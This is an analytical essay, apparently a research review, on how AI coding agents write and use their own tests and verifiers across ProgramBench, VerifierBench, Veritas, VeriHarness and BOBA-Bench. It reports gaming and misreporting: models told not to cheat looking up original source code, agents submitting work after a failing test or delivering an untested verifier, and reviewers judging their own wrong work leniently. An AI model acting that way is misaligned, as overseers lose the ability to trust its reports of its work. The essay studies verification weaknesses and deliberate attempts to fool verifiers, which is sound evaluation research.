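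An agent running on Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote the grading tests. It read each program's source code and existing tests, tried many inputs and turned the results into new tests. It kept adding tests to reach code that earlier tests had missed. The final collection has 248,853 tests, with a median of 770 per program.

In a sample of 100 programs, the agent's tests ran an average of 79.7% of the lines of code, compared with 56.8% for the projects' own tests. On 12 projects with dedicated tests of the whole program, the agent's tests ran slightly less of the code than the projects' own, 62.2% compared with 66.1%. These figures don't measure whether the tests checked the results of the lines they ran. Without quality checks, an average of 18.5% of the tests for a program passed even a dummy program. After an automatic check flagged weak tests and the agent revised them, the share fell to 3.7%, and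 Yang and colleagues removed those remaining tests.

So an agent could write a reasonably broad test suite when it had the source code, a correct program whose behavior it could record, and an automatic check for weak tests. An agent attempting a ProgramBench task has the correct program but not the source code, and it doesn't have to revise weak tests or write any tests at all.

Yang and colleagues also tested four models with internet access and told them not to cheat. A panel of nine AI judges flagged 20% to 36% of the attempts by the three stronger models, mostly for looking up the original source code. The judges often disagreed, partly because it wasn't clear whether reading the code of a library the program used counted as cheating. Yang and colleagues decided that blocking the internet was simpler and more reliable.

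### Whether ProgramBench is fair

The agent that wrote the tests could read the source code, so it might have tested features that an agent without the code couldn't reasonably find. Yang and colleagues reply that anyone can learn what a test expects by running the same command on the original program. They also audited all 200 programs and found no tests that used options or subcommands missing from the documentation.

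*Is ProgramBench Impossible?* gives an apparent counterexample. For seqtk, a tool for analysing biological sequences, the tests use two subcommands that don't appear in the documentation given to the agent. The agent could run them in the original program, but only if it guessed their names. This case casts doubt on the audit, but it doesn't show how many other programs have the same problem.

Even a few tests like these could matter a great deal, because one failure is enough to stop a program from counting as rebuilt. Suppose that one test in a thousand depends on something the agent can't reasonably discover. If these tests are spread at random, the chance that a suite of 770 tests contains none is

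$$0.999^{770} \approx 46\%$$

More than half of the programs of that size would then be practically impossible to rebuild in full. But those unfair tests would hardly affect whether an agent passed 95% of the suite, and even Opus 4.7 did that on only 3% of programs. Unfair tests could therefore explain why no model fully rebuilt a program, but they can't explain most of the failures unless they are common.

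A commenter on the same post points out that one program's suite lists 79 tests, about a tenth of the total, as ignored because the original program fails them. Yang and colleagues deliberately discard such tests, so they don't affect the score, though the commenter takes them as a sign that the tests are bad. The discarded tests do suggest how often an agent can write a test that rejects correct work, even when it can see the source code. An agent that has the original program can catch such tests by running them on it first.

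In *Thoughts on ProgramBench Part 1*, Cheng (2026) objects that agents write poor tests of whole programs without human oversight. Cheng bases this on experience and on the tests for one program, cmatrix. Cheng also argues that software developers rarely have a finished program to copy unless they are reverse engineering. This is a fair criticism of ProgramBench as a measure of general software development, but it applies less to replacing an old system such as the invoicing program.

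### Supplied tests and self-written tests

Claude Opus 4.7 did far better on MirrorCode than on ProgramBench. MirrorCode's example tests may explain the difference, but the benchmarks also differ in other ways.

| | MirrorCode, June results | ProgramBench, at release |
|---|---|---|
| Programs | 25 | 200 |
| Can the agent run the original? | Yes | Yes |
| Tests the agent can see | About two thirds | None |
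| Limit per attempt | 1 billion tokens (different for large programs), no time limit | 6 hours and 1,000 steps |
| Needed for success | Pass every test | Pass every test |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 56% | 0% |

The difference in spending is especially large, at $251 for gotree against an average of $3.81 per program in ProgramBench. The example tests may partly explain this difference, since a list of failing tests gives an agent a reason to continue and something specific to fix. ProgramBench agents usually stopped long before they had to, so a higher limit alone would probably not have helped much. The two sets of programs also differ, and some of ProgramBench's tests may be unfair, so the gap between 56% and 0% can't be used to estimate how much the example tests help.

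A later experiment on ProgramBench avoids some of these problems by changing how the agent works, but keeps the same programs and hidden tests. *ProgramGym* (Yang, Bao and colleagues, 2026) splits the work between two roles. An analyst explores the original program and writes down how it behaves, and an implementer writes the code from those notes without access to the original. The analyst then compares the new program with the original and lists the differences for the implementer to fix. The two repeat this for a set number of rounds. If a round leaves the program unable to compile and new attempts don't help, the harness goes back to the last version that worked.

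With this workflow, the small model Qwen3.8-27B passed 55.7% of the hidden tests, up from 34.9%. Training the model on similar tasks without the workflow raised its score to only 42.8%. Using both raised it to 56.3%, barely more than the workflow alone. Both scores with the workflow were higher than Claude Opus 4.7's score without it, though Opus would probably have benefited from the workflow too.

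This is better evidence that agents can create useful feedback for themselves. The analyst received no tests, yet it found enough real differences to improve the program substantially. Some of the improvement may have come from other parts of the workflow, such as the compilation checks or the fixed number of rounds, which kept the agents from stopping early. The scores are also only shares of tests passed, and a program that scores 56% is far from a working replacement.

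*Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that Claude Fable 5's safeguards sent some test prompts to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8. On ProgramBench the fallback rate was 100%, so a score published for Fable 5 may largely reflect Opus 4.8's performance.

To test directly whether supplied feedback helps, researchers could give some agents part of ProgramBench's tests, keep the rest hidden, and compare the results with those of agents that saw no tests, using the same programs and budget. *Is ProgramBench Impossible?* suggests giving agents this kind of feedback, partly because software engineers normally have it.

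ProgramBench is an easy case for an agent that has to check its own work, even though it supplies no tests. The agent only has to think of good inputs, because the original program gives the correct output for each one. On the invoicing job, the agent would have no original program to give it the correct output for the second currency.

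## Experiments on the verifiers that agents write

An agent on a ProgramBench task has to check its own work, but the benchmark scores only the program it produces. A low score could mean that the agent wrote bad tests, wrote none, or couldn't fix the bugs its tests found. Three experiments from late 2026 study the checking separately. In VerifierBench and Veritas, agents wrote only a verifier, and researchers ran it on work they already knew to be right or wrong. In VeriHarness, a model checked several of its own attempts at reports and spreadsheets.

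### VerifierBench

Yin and colleagues built VerifierBench from 222 tasks in six existing benchmarks. In 95 of the tasks, the verifier checks which software functions an agent called and with what inputs. In another 80, it checks what an agent did in a simulated setting, such as a bank or a shop, and how the records there changed. The remaining 47 are repairs to real open-source software.

The agent gets the same instructions and environment as an agent doing the task, and has up to 90 minutes to write a verifier. It can test the verifier on solutions it makes up, but it doesn't see anyone else's. Yin and colleagues then ran each verifier on hidden cases, about 22 per task and 4,993 in total. The 1,566 correct cases include a reference solution for each task, versions of it with harmless changes in form, and solutions that take a different approach. The 3,427 wrong cases include unfinished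 work, near misses and 798 deliberate attempts to fool a verifier.

The score combines two percentages, each averaged over the tasks:

$$\text{score} = \text{right work accepted} + \text{wrong work rejected} - 100$$

Yin and colleagues ran 19 models in a common harness and scored the verifiers each model wrote. A perfect verifier scores 100, and one that accepts everything or rejects everything scores 0. GPT-6 Astra had the highest score, 62.1. Its verifiers accepted 67.4% of correct work and rejected 94.6% of incorrect work. Claude Opus 4.8 came second with 54.0, and the lowest score was 10.6.

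Every model's verifiers rejected wrong work more reliably than they accepted correct work. Depending on the model, they rejected 79.2% to 96.3% of wrong work and accepted 21.1% to 70.2% of correct work. Averaged over all 19 models, the gap varied greatly by type of task.

| What the verifier checks | Right work accepted | Wrong work rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Function calls | 79.2% | 85.8% |
| Actions and records in a simulated setting | 27.7% | 85.2% |
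| Software repairs | 40.2% | 90.6% |

A request to cancel five reservations largely determines which functions an agent must call, so few unexpected answers can be correct. But a programmer can often fix the same fault in several places, and a bank clerk can look up different records and reach the same result. This may be why verifiers for programming and banking tasks rejected so much correct work. A verifier can also seem secure just because it accepts so little. In the simulated settings, GPT-5.6 Sol's verifiers accepted none of the attempts to fool them, but they accepted only 23% of the correct work.

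### Verifiers that reject everything

Most verifiers accepted either all of the right cases for their task or none of them, so the average acceptance rate of 67% did not come from verifiers that were all slightly too strict. In one batch of 222 verifiers that GPT-6 Astra wrote, 123 accepted every right case, 23 accepted some, and 76 accepted none. Of those 76, 75 also rejected every wrong case. For each of the nine models that Yin and colleagues had detailed records for, verifiers that rejected everything produced 88% to 96% of the false rejections.

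The published figures for that batch imply, however, that the other 147 verifiers rejected only about 3% of correct work and accepted about 8% of incorrect work. In three more batches with different settings, the same calculation gives 2% to 3% for false rejections and 10% to 11% for false acceptances. False acceptance therefore seems to be the bigger problem among verifiers that accept at least some work.

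These rates show how far an agent could trust the work its verifier accepts. If 30% of the agent's attempts are right, and the verifier accepts 97% of right attempts and 10% of wrong ones, about 81% of accepted work is right. This is only a rough estimate, because Yin and colleagues constructed the wrong cases rather than sampling them from the mistakes agents usually make.

In one of the banking tasks, GPT-6 Astra, running in Claude Code, wrote a verifier that rejected all nine correct cases. The task requires a customer-service agent to submit a card application and record the reason for a closure. The agent may also look up the customer's past disputes, which changes nothing in the bank's records. GPT-6 Astra gave the verifier a list of permitted operations so that it could catch unrelated changes, but left out the dispute lookup, which all nine correct cases included. GPT-6 Astra missed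 the problem even though a verifier that rejects everything should be easy to catch, since one correct solution is enough to expose it.

The agent did try its verifier on a solution it believed was right, but that solution also left out the lookup, so it couldn't reveal the gap. The trial then failed because the agent had already used all 20 of its allowed runs of the simulated bank. The agent acknowledged in its final message that it hadn't finished testing, but it delivered the verifier anyway.

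Yin and colleagues examined 16 verifiers with unjustified checks. For eight, as in the bank-card task, no trial with a correct solution had ever passed. The other eight had passed their agents' trials because the agents tried only solutions that the faulty check allowed. One of these checked repairs to Django, a toolkit for building websites. The agent wanted to stop repairs from tampering with the tests, so it banned changes to several kinds of file, including every file named `__init__.py`. All four correct repairs changed an ordinary program file with that name. The agent's trial repair changed a different file and passed. Yin and colleagues picked the 16 verifiers to explain failures, so the even split doesn't show how common each cause is.

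Knight and Leveson found that programmers shared blind spots, and the same problem appears here between a verifier and the examples used to test it. An agent that assumes every invoice number has eight digits will probably write that into its verifier and then test it on invoices with eight-digit numbers. More trials of the same kind wouldn't help. Yin and colleagues suggest tracing each condition in the verifier back to the task's instructions, then changing something the instructions leave open and seeing whether the verifier still accepts the work. They didn't test how well this works.

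### More reasoning and other harnesses

When GPT-6 Astra wrote verifiers with high reasoning effort instead of low, its score rose by 0.5 points in the common harness and fell by 1.3 in Claude Code. In both harnesses, it did better on software repairs and worse in the simulated settings. On function calls in the common harness, its verifiers accepted 63 more correct cases but 128 more incorrect ones.

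The agent seems to have spent much of the extra effort on exploring. Of the 127 tasks where it could run the environment, it tried to exceed its 20-run limit on 4 at low effort and 77 at high effort. On 30 of 32 customer-service tasks, it hit the limit before writing any of the verifier, which left no runs for testing. More reasoning might have helped if the agent had saved some runs for testing or had been given more runs, but the experiment didn't test either.

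Changing the harness had a larger effect, but the direction varied. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 66.2 in Claude Code, the highest score overall, compared with 54.0 in the common harness. GPT-5.6 Sol fell from 52.9 in the common harness to 26.2 in Codex, its maker's harness. Reasoning settings and tools also differed between the harnesses, so these changes can't be attributed to any one feature.

One task suggests that it helps an agent to do the task itself before writing a verifier. A shop's customer wants to exchange an earbud for the cheapest one with a particular level of water resistance. In Claude Code, Opus carried out the exchange in the simulated shop, saved the resulting records, and wrote a verifier that used them as the standard for comparison. The verifier judged all 17 cases correctly. In the common harness, Opus wrote down an expected exchange that it had never successfully run,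 and its verifier rejected all nine correct cases. Doing the task first gives an agent at least one solution it has seen work, although a mistake in that solution would carry over to the verifier.

### Faults in verifiers that people wrote

Yin and colleagues started with 267 tasks and dropped 45 because their existing verifiers were faulty. The dropped tasks included all 37 that came from Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line tasks. For 35 of those 37, the program that read the test results counted skipped tests as passes.

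In early 2026, OpenAI stopped using SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 repair tasks that developers had already screened. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of the 27.6% of tasks that models often failed. At least 59.4% of these, or about 82 of the 500 tasks, had tests that rejected correct work. OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro instead. Five months later, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimated that about 30% of that benchmark's tasks were broken.

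Other kinds of benchmark have similar faults. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026) audited failing verdicts on five benchmarks for agents that operate a computer and found that 15.3% were wrong, mostly because the verifier had rejected valid work and sometimes because the task was broken. One agent correctly listed five book recommendations but was still marked as failing. *FrontierPhysics* (2026), a benchmark of physics research, found that 9 of 168 runs had failed even though the agent's results were correct.

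These audits started with work that had failed, so they had little chance of finding wrong work that had passed. Zhang and colleagues instead ran deliberately altered solutions through the verifiers of six benchmarks. They found some verifiers that were too strict, but most of the faulty ones were too lenient.

| Benchmark | Tasks tested | Faults confirmed by running the verifier |
|---|---|---|
| Agents' Last Exam (professional work) | 82 | 27 accept wrong work or reject right work |
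| τ²-bench (customer service) | 146 | 33 accept a near miss, and in 24 more the check on records can't detect an agent that did nothing |
| DeepSWE (programming) | 106 | 36 give full marks to a solution with a piece missing |
| MCP-Atlas (use of tools) | 500 | 72 change their verdict on identical work, and 47 reject a correct paraphrase |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 (command line) | 33 | 6 accept output that breaks a requirement |
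| TB-Science (scientific computing) | 39 | 3 accept output that breaks a requirement |

One verifier in Agents' Last Exam compares only a few overall counts, so it gives full marks to a program that assigns every transaction to "unknown customer". Another passes a medical analysis in which random numbers have replaced the patients' survival times.

*From Dead Code and Static Requirements to Working Engines* mostly found false rejections in its audit, but it also describes a serious false acceptance. The task was to write a fluid simulator, which normally divides space into a grid and calculates the flow in each cell. A 134-line program with no grid got full marks by evaluating formulas printed in the task's specification.

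The human standard that agents fall short of is therefore itself flawed. The faults also complicate any experiment that grades agents' verifiers against human-written ones, because an agent loses marks when its verifier is correctly stricter than the official one. Yin and colleagues used mutation testing and five other checks to screen the verifiers they kept, and Zhang and colleagues removed the faulty verdicts they found. Both teams acknowledge that some errors may remain.

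### Veritas

Besides auditing existing verifiers, Zhang and colleagues built Veritas, a harness for writing new ones. It addresses the two difficulties they had identified, unstated requirements and the lack of any work to test a verifier on. It also addresses a third, that an agent can easily write a check that needs information the verifier won't have. The agent can explore the whole environment while it writes, but the verifier runs later and may have access to much less, perhaps only a conversation and the database before and after that conversation.

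Veritas deals with this by telling the agent exactly what the verifier will receive and to trust records over conversation, because an agent can claim to have cancelled a booking when it hasn't. For unstated requirements, Veritas supplies a searchable library of 19,603 rules and example requirements from finance, law, airlines and banking. Instead of tests, it gives the agent nine principles for writing verifiers. One is to make each comparison as loose as possible while still telling right work from wrong.

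Zhang and colleagues took a successful run of one banking task and removed the step in which the agent logged that it had checked the customer's identity. A verifier written without the three remedies accepted the altered run because the customer had mentioned a date of birth in the conversation. The Veritas verifier checked the database for the log entry and rejected the run.

The library helped Claude Code write a verifier for an airline task in which a silver member asked to use all of her free baggage allowance. Claude Code couldn't see the airline's policy. Without the library, it looked at past bookings in the cheapest class, found no bags on any of them, and concluded that the allowance was zero. With the library, it found an example from another task in which a silver member flying in economy had two free bags. It then guessed, correctly, that the cheapest class would allow one fewer.

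Zhang and colleagues measured how well each harness's verifiers agreed with the official verdicts. Plain percentage agreement would be misleading. If 80 of 100 attempts are wrong, a verifier that rejects everything agrees with the official verdicts 80% of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

$$\kappa = \frac{A - C}{1 - C}, \qquad C = vw + (1-v)(1-w)$$

Here *A* is the observed agreement and *C* is the agreement expected by chance when the verifier accepts a share *v* of attempts and a share *w* are right according to the official verdicts. For the verifier that rejects everything, both *A* and *C* are 0.8, so kappa is 0. For a verifier that accepts 15 of the 20 right attempts and 5 of the 80 wrong ones, *A* is 0.9 and *C* is 0.68, so kappa is about 0.69. Zhang and colleagues count a missing verdict as an error, which penalises a harness that fails to deliver a working verifier.

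The same model, GLM-5.2, ran in Veritas and in seven ordinary harnesses. Veritas is OpenCode, one of those seven, with the three remedies added.

| Benchmark | OpenCode | Best of the seven | Veritas |
|---|---|---|---|
| τ²-bench | 0.563 | 0.726 | 0.787 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 0.678 | 0.693 | 0.720 |
| Terminal-Bench | 0.336 | 0.387 | 0.465 |
| TB-Science | 0.474 | 0.474 | 0.548 |

Veritas's improvement over OpenCode on τ²-bench is large, but its lead over the best ordinary harness is less certain, because two runs of plain Claude Code differed by 0.083, more than that lead. Zhang and colleagues also designed the remedies using tasks from τ²-bench and SWE-bench. The benchmarks in the lower two rows are a fairer test because the researchers added them only after finalizing the design.

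The nine principles mattered most on τ²-bench. Without them, kappa fell to 0.250, well below plain OpenCode, because the agent used the extra information to add checks that rejected correct work. Veritas also doesn't suit every model. GPT-5.6 Sol wrote better verifiers in Codex on all three benchmarks where Zhang and colleagues could compare the two harnesses, though two other models did better in Veritas than in their makers' own harnesses.

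Veritas's verifiers still often rejected correct solutions, which was also the main weakness of the verifiers in VerifierBench. On Terminal-Bench, Veritas's verifiers accepted only 45% of the reference solutions, although they rejected 97% of attempts in which the agent had done nothing.

Two of Zhang and colleagues' cases show what an agent's verifier can check when the agent doesn't have the right answer. In one, the task was to write a program that finds damage in a metal plate from ultrasonic signals, but the agent had signals only from an undamaged plate. The Veritas verifier altered those signals to imitate damage at three chosen points, so the correct locations were known. It rejected a placeholder that always gave the centre of the plate, which plain OpenCode's verifier accepted. In the other case, the task was to predict certain positions in six protein sequences, and the agent had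 no way to create examples with known answers. Verifiers from two ordinary harnesses relied on a guessed answer and rejected the only right solution. The Veritas verifiers checked little more than the format and the type of molecule at each position, so they accepted the right solution but would also accept many wrong ones.

Zhang and colleagues also tried to improve Veritas over 32 rounds of changes and kept only four. They rejected a change that tested each verifier on made-up examples of incorrect work. Similar examples had removed false acceptances in the experiment by Zhou and colleagues, but they can't reveal when a verifier rejects correct work, which was the more common fault with Veritas.

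### VeriHarness

VerifierBench and Veritas mostly cover work that a program can grade. *VeriHarness* tests how well a model checks reports, spreadsheets and other office work, along with some code. The model attempts each task ten times, then checks its attempts against one another and against the source files, without access to the correct answers or the grading criteria.

Trusting the most common answer from ten attempts proved unreliable when *VeriHarness* examined it with Claude Opus 4.8 on tasks in banking, law and consulting. All ten attempts agreed on 917 points, such as a figure or a legal conclusion, but the benchmark's graders judged 34% of the agreed answers to be wrong, and a vote could not correct those errors. The attempts disagreed on another 775 points. At least one attempt was right on 74% of those, but the most common answer was right on only 47%, so a vote would discard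 many right answers.

VeriHarness divides the checking between two agents that can't see each other's work. One investigates disagreements between attempts at the task, and the other looks for evidence against answers that all the attempts share. For example, a task asks for a company's revenue for the 2025 financial year, as given in its final report. Two attempts give 100 million dollars, from a draft, and a third gives 120 million dollars, from the final report. The first agent finds that the final report replaced the draft, so the amount should be 120 million. The second finds that the company reports in euros, although every attempt said dollars. The model then combines their findings in a fresh context and corrects the answer to 120 million euros, which none of the attempts gave.

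VeriHarness raised Gemini 3.5 Flash's average score across five benchmarks from 47.2 for a single attempt to 53.4 (a gain of 6.2 points), and Claude Opus 4.8's from 49.6 to 56.1 (6.4 points before rounding). Majority voting gained less than one point with either model. When the model only had to pick the best attempt, giving it the source files and tools without the two-part procedure or its written checking instructions gained about two points, while VeriHarness gained over four. The rest of VeriHarness's gain came from corrections.

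Shared errors remained hard to find. When all ten attempts gave the same answer, choosing among them gained almost nothing. The agent that challenged shared answers never overturned a correct one, but it missed many wrong ones. For about 70% of the wrong answers it missed, it had checked a correct step that came before the mistake. On the invoicing job, such an agent might confirm every price and tax rate without noticing that all ten programs round the sum.

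The model improved the checking instructions by rewriting them after it saw graders' verdicts on its failures. On new tasks, the instructions it developed from scratch beat the ones people had written. In separate runs on two benchmarks, it arrived at the rule that a recalculation doesn't confirm the other attempts just because it matches them. But an agent facing a new kind of work would not have graders' verdicts to learn from.

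Making ten attempts is also expensive. The researchers spent over $100,000 on about 26,000 attempts, or roughly $40 for every ten. Choosing among ten attempts by Opus cost only another $3.92, and making corrections cost about three times that. On a project the size of Carlini's compiler, ten attempts would cost around $200,000, not counting any checking.

### Writing a verifier once and revising it

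An agent that works for days keeps running its tests on its own work, and each unexpected result gives it a chance to find a mistake in the tests. All three experiments leave this out. In VerifierBench and Veritas, the agent writes its verifier within an hour and a half or two hours, before it has seen any real attempt, and can't change it afterwards. VeriHarness checks a set of finished attempts in a single pass.

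Repeated revision seems to improve tests on small tasks. *REAgent* (2026) describes a system that writes tests while it repairs faults in real software. A test counted as correct if it failed before the known repair and passed after it, and the share of correct tests rose with more rounds. Many tests were still imperfect, but *REAgent* found that even imperfect tests can substantially improve repairs. However, *Rethinking the Value of Agent-Generated Tests for LLM-Based Software Engineering Agents* (2026) warns that a test that expects the wrong result can misdirect a repair.

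Revision should help most with the verifiers that reject everything, which caused most of the false rejections in VerifierBench. On a long project, no version of the work would pass such a verifier, so a capable agent would have good reason to suspect the verifier. Scores from verifiers that agents write only once may therefore overstate the problem of false rejection on projects that last several days.

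Revision should help less with false acceptances, because a test that passes every day gives the agent no reason to look at it again.

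## Experiments on agents that build on their own unchecked work

When a mistake gets past an agent's tests, the agent builds its next piece of work on it. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, by Alejandro Cuadron and Arpit Gupta of Amazon, measures the effect of such mistakes. In its benchmark, BOBA-Bench, an agent handles twenty requests in a row on the same software project and never learns whether its work was right.

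### Chains of twenty requests

Cuadron and Gupta built 280 of these chains from the histories of 140 open-source Python projects. Each request reproduces a change that the developers made, typically about 70 lines of code in three files. A language model wrote the request from the tests the developers had added with the change, and those tests became the hidden tests. The agent starts each request in a fresh conversation, with the project as it left it after the previous request. It can run code and tests, and submits when it thinks it has finished. The next request follows even if the work was wrong. A chain counts as complete if the final project passes every hidden test that still applies.

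Over eight attempts per chain, the ten models completed an average of 51% of chains. Claude Opus 4.8 had the lowest rate, 39%, and Claude Opus 5.5 the highest, 67%. Cuadron and Gupta put the success rate on single requests much higher, at 95%, in line with the 93% to 97% that the models achieved in control runs on the developers' own code.

Compounding errors explain much of the gap between 95% and 51%. An agent that gets each request right 95% of the time has only a 36% chance of getting twenty right in a row if it never repairs a mistake. The real chains behaved similarly. While a chain was still free of failures, each new request failed 3% to 6% of the time, depending on the model, and this rate did not fall as the chain went on. Agents completed only 39% of chains without a failure. The 51% figure is higher because they sometimes repaired the damage before the chain ended.

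Flaws in the benchmark may have caused some failures. A model re-examined the suspicious ones and classified about 17% of all failures as caused by hidden tests that were stricter than the request or conflicted with it. However, another model or another attempt had passed nearly all of the suspect requests. The projects are also small, and half had fewer than about 420 lines of code when their first chain began.

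### Who wrote the code, and whether it was right

The fall from 95% to 51% doesn't by itself show that agents do worse when they build on their own code. If they do, it could be because that code is hard to extend or because it contains mistakes. To separate these explanations, Cuadron and Gupta gave agents the same request on two versions of a project, one where the developers had written the earlier code and one where the agent had written it, retrying each earlier request until the code passed the hidden tests.

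Across eleven models, agents did 1 point worse on average on their own code, and at most 3.6 points worse. The comparison leaves out stretches of work that an agent never got right, so the difference may be larger on harder projects.

In the next experiment, Cuadron and Gupta took requests on which an agent had submitted wrong work, let the agent continue as if the work were right, and counted only failures of the next request's own tests. Requests that follow a mistake tend to be harder, so three of the models also attempted those requests on the developers' code for comparison.

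| Model | Failure rate after an uncaught mistake | Failure rate for the same requests on the developers' code | Failure rate after the agent repaired the mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 21.8% | 13.1% | 5.7% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 28.5% | 13.5% | 5.1% |
| Kimi K3 | 25.0% | 5.6% | 3.4% |

An uncaught mistake therefore raised the failure rate on the next request by 9 to 19 percentage points, though the estimate for Fable 5 is uncertain enough that the true effect could be zero. The last column probably overstates the benefit of repair, because the mistakes that agents repaired may have been on easier projects.

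The damage also seems to grow as failures accumulate. Averaged over the ten models, agents succeeded on 93.5% of requests when no earlier request was still failing, 88.3% when one was, 82.4% with two and 73.6% with three or more. Harder projects have more failures, which explains some of this decline.

Patel, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Is Agent Code Less Maintainable Than Human Code?*, found a larger penalty for building on agent code. In their method, CodeThread, an agent rewrites functions that the researchers have removed from a project, and the result must pass the project's existing tests. An agent then makes a further change, either to this version or to the developers' original. Building on agent code lowered success by up to 13.1 points. The drop averaged about 4 points across 16 combinations of model and benchmark, and four of them had no drop. The study used older models, such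 as Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.

Standard measures of messy code mostly failed to explain CodeThread's penalty. Changes the agent had made to input checks or error handling were a clearer sign of trouble. These changes had passed the existing tests, so part of the penalty probably comes from undetected mistakes, which would fit with BOBA-Bench.

Unlike the previous two experiments, *SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) made agents keep building on their own designs for a whole program. The agents built 36 programs from scratch, each in three to eight stages. One is a code-search tool that handles only Python files at first and must later support five more languages. An agent that assumes Python in every part of the first version has a lot to rewrite.

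None of the 15 models got a program right at every stage. The best, GPT-5.5, passed all the tests, including those from earlier stages, at 14.8% of stages. Excluding the earlier tests raises that to 28.1%, so the tests were demanding even apart from any accumulated damage. The code grew more repetitive in about three quarters of runs, and in a similar share, more of its complexity ended up in a few large functions.

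Instructions to write cleaner code improved the first version but did not slow the decline afterwards or make the programs more correct. With them, GPT-5.5's code was much cleaner but passed only 9.2% of stages. Clean code alone evidently doesn't prevent mistakes across a few stages, though messy code might do more harm across fifty.

### How the mistakes got through

Agents in BOBA-Bench ran tests before 97% of submissions, but a passing run barely predicted whether the submission was correct. Of the submissions that followed a passing run, 8.3% failed the hidden tests or broke an earlier feature, compared with 8.6% of all submissions. The agents' tests may still have helped by exposing other mistakes that the agents fixed before submitting.

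In at least 43 of 300 silent misses that Cuadron and Gupta sampled, the agent submitted its work even though the last result it had seen for a test it ran was a failure. The same test later failed in grading.

In 44% of the chains that failed, the first failure was in something that had worked before, usually a feature that the same agent had added for an earlier request. One chain used Cleo, a toolkit for writing command-line programs. GPT-5.6 was asked to add three markers, each of which should turn a function into a command when a programmer places it above the function. It added them correctly. It was then asked, in a fresh conversation, to make the markers work together on one function. Because the markers were only one change old, GPT-5.6 assumed there was no earlier behaviour to preserve, and it rewrote them so that two of the three no longer worked alone.

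GPT-5.6 ran 41 tests on that part of the program, and all of them passed because the hidden tests for the first request weren't in the project. One saved test of a marker used alone would have exposed the mistake.

Agents rarely found such damage later. Only 27% of the tests that failed during a chain passed again, typically after one or two more requests. Old failures account for most of the difference in pass rate between single requests and requests inside chains, where agents passed only 66% to 84%. Agents made a new mistake on about 9% of requests in chains. On another 18%, they made no new mistake but left an old one in place.

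In BOBA-Bench, mistakes that survived the first couple of requests mostly stayed until the end. This conflicts with the two-state model's assumption that an agent has the same chance of finding an old mistake at every step, and it weakens the case that an agent can work indefinitely.

A second agent could review each piece of work before the next request. To test this, Cuadron and Gupta gave each of the ten models 2,180 finished pieces of work, half right and half wrong. The reviewers could write and run tests, but they judged correctly only 53% of the time. Seven models accepted 77% to 95% of the wrong work. The other three, all from OpenAI, were stricter but also rejected 41% to 58% of the right work. The best reviewer, Claude Opus 5.5, rejected 23% of the wrong work and 8% of the right work.

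These results look far worse than those on VerifierBench, where every model's verifiers rejected most wrong work. This may be because every wrong piece of work in BOBA-Bench came from an agent that had already finished checking it, so the easy mistakes were gone. A reviewer on a long project would also mostly face mistakes that the agent's own checks had missed.

The three OpenAI models also judged their own work more leniently, accepting 68% to 82% of their own wrong submissions but 37% to 52% of other models'. They accepted more of their own correct submissions too, so this looks more like general leniency than an inability to see particular mistakes.

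Writing tests without seeing the code didn't solve the problem. Four models wrote test suites from the requests alone, and the developers' correct code passed only 30% to 56% of the suites, depending on the model.

### What an outside check recovered

Cuadron and Gupta then repeated the chains, this time giving the agent one chance to repair its work before the next request if hidden tests failed. They told the agent that verification had failed but didn't identify the fault. Average completion rose from 51% to 59%. GLM-5.3 gained most, going from 46% to 69%, while GPT-5.6 gained only 1 point.

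Repairs also broke some working features, raising the share of chains in which this happened by 3 to 9 percentage points. Each repair took place in a fresh conversation, so the agent had to work out what its earlier code did before changing it.

Specific feedback helped much more than extra rounds of repair. When the message named the failing tests, Claude Opus 5.5 repaired 44.5% of its failures in one round. With the bare message, it repaired 16.8% in one round and 28.8% in four. GPT-6.1 Sol showed the same pattern. This suggests that an agent that writes its own tests would do better with many small tests than with a single pass-or-fail result for the whole project, because the name of a failing test shows where to look.

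The message was about as accurate as possible because it came from the hidden tests. An agent's own verifier would miss some failures and raise false alarms. Cuadron and Gupta tested false alarms with two models that kept one conversation for the whole chain. Rejecting one correct submission in ten lowered completion by at most 2 points, but rejecting half of them erased most of the gain. When each repair started a fresh conversation, agents made a passing test fail in roughly 4% to 11% of needless repairs, compared with under 2% in a single conversation.

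### Whether memory and saved tests would help

BOBA-Bench tests agents under harsh conditions. The agents don't know that more requests will follow, so they have little reason to leave notes or tests for later. They are also told not to modify tests, and they work in a simple harness. All of these conditions could be different for a real team of agents.

When four models repeated 58 of the chains in Codex and two other harnesses, none completed more chains than before. Each request still began in a fresh conversation, though, and the model wasn't told whether the previous request had succeeded.

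Memory may matter more. In separate runs, agents kept one conversation for a whole chain. Claude Fable 5 got every request right the first time in 66% of these chains, compared with 36% with fresh conversations. Three other models that ran both ways did 11 to 16 points better with one conversation. Cuadron and Gupta did not design these runs as a comparison, and some settings may have differed, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

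Memory isn't enough on larger jobs, however. *SWE-Milestone* (Deng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 98 larger pieces of development in seven well-known projects. The agents used commercial harnesses such as Claude Code and kept their context from one piece to the next, with summaries of older material. Scores reflected both how many new features worked and how many old ones broke. Agents scored over 80% on separate pieces, but the best model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 38% when it had to build on its own work.

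Agents in SWE-Milestone kept adding working features at a nearly steady rate, but the features they broke accumulated. *EvoWeb* (2026) reports a similar weakness on web applications, where agents found it harder to fit new work to earlier requests than to add new functions. The models in SWE-Milestone date from early 2026, and later models would probably score higher. Unlike BOBA-Bench, SWE-Milestone also can't separate the harm done by old mistakes from the difficulty of building on agent code.

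The best evidence on saved tests comes from an early version of one of BOBA-Bench's control experiments. This version left the developers' tests for earlier requests in the project, where the agent could run them. GPT-5.6 and Claude Fable 5 succeeded on the next request 4 to 5 percentage points more often than in the later version, which hid those tests. That is a large effect, because these models failed only about 5% to 7% of requests without the tests. If saved tests cut the failure rate from 6% to 2%, the chance of completing twenty requests without a failure would rise from 29% to 67%.

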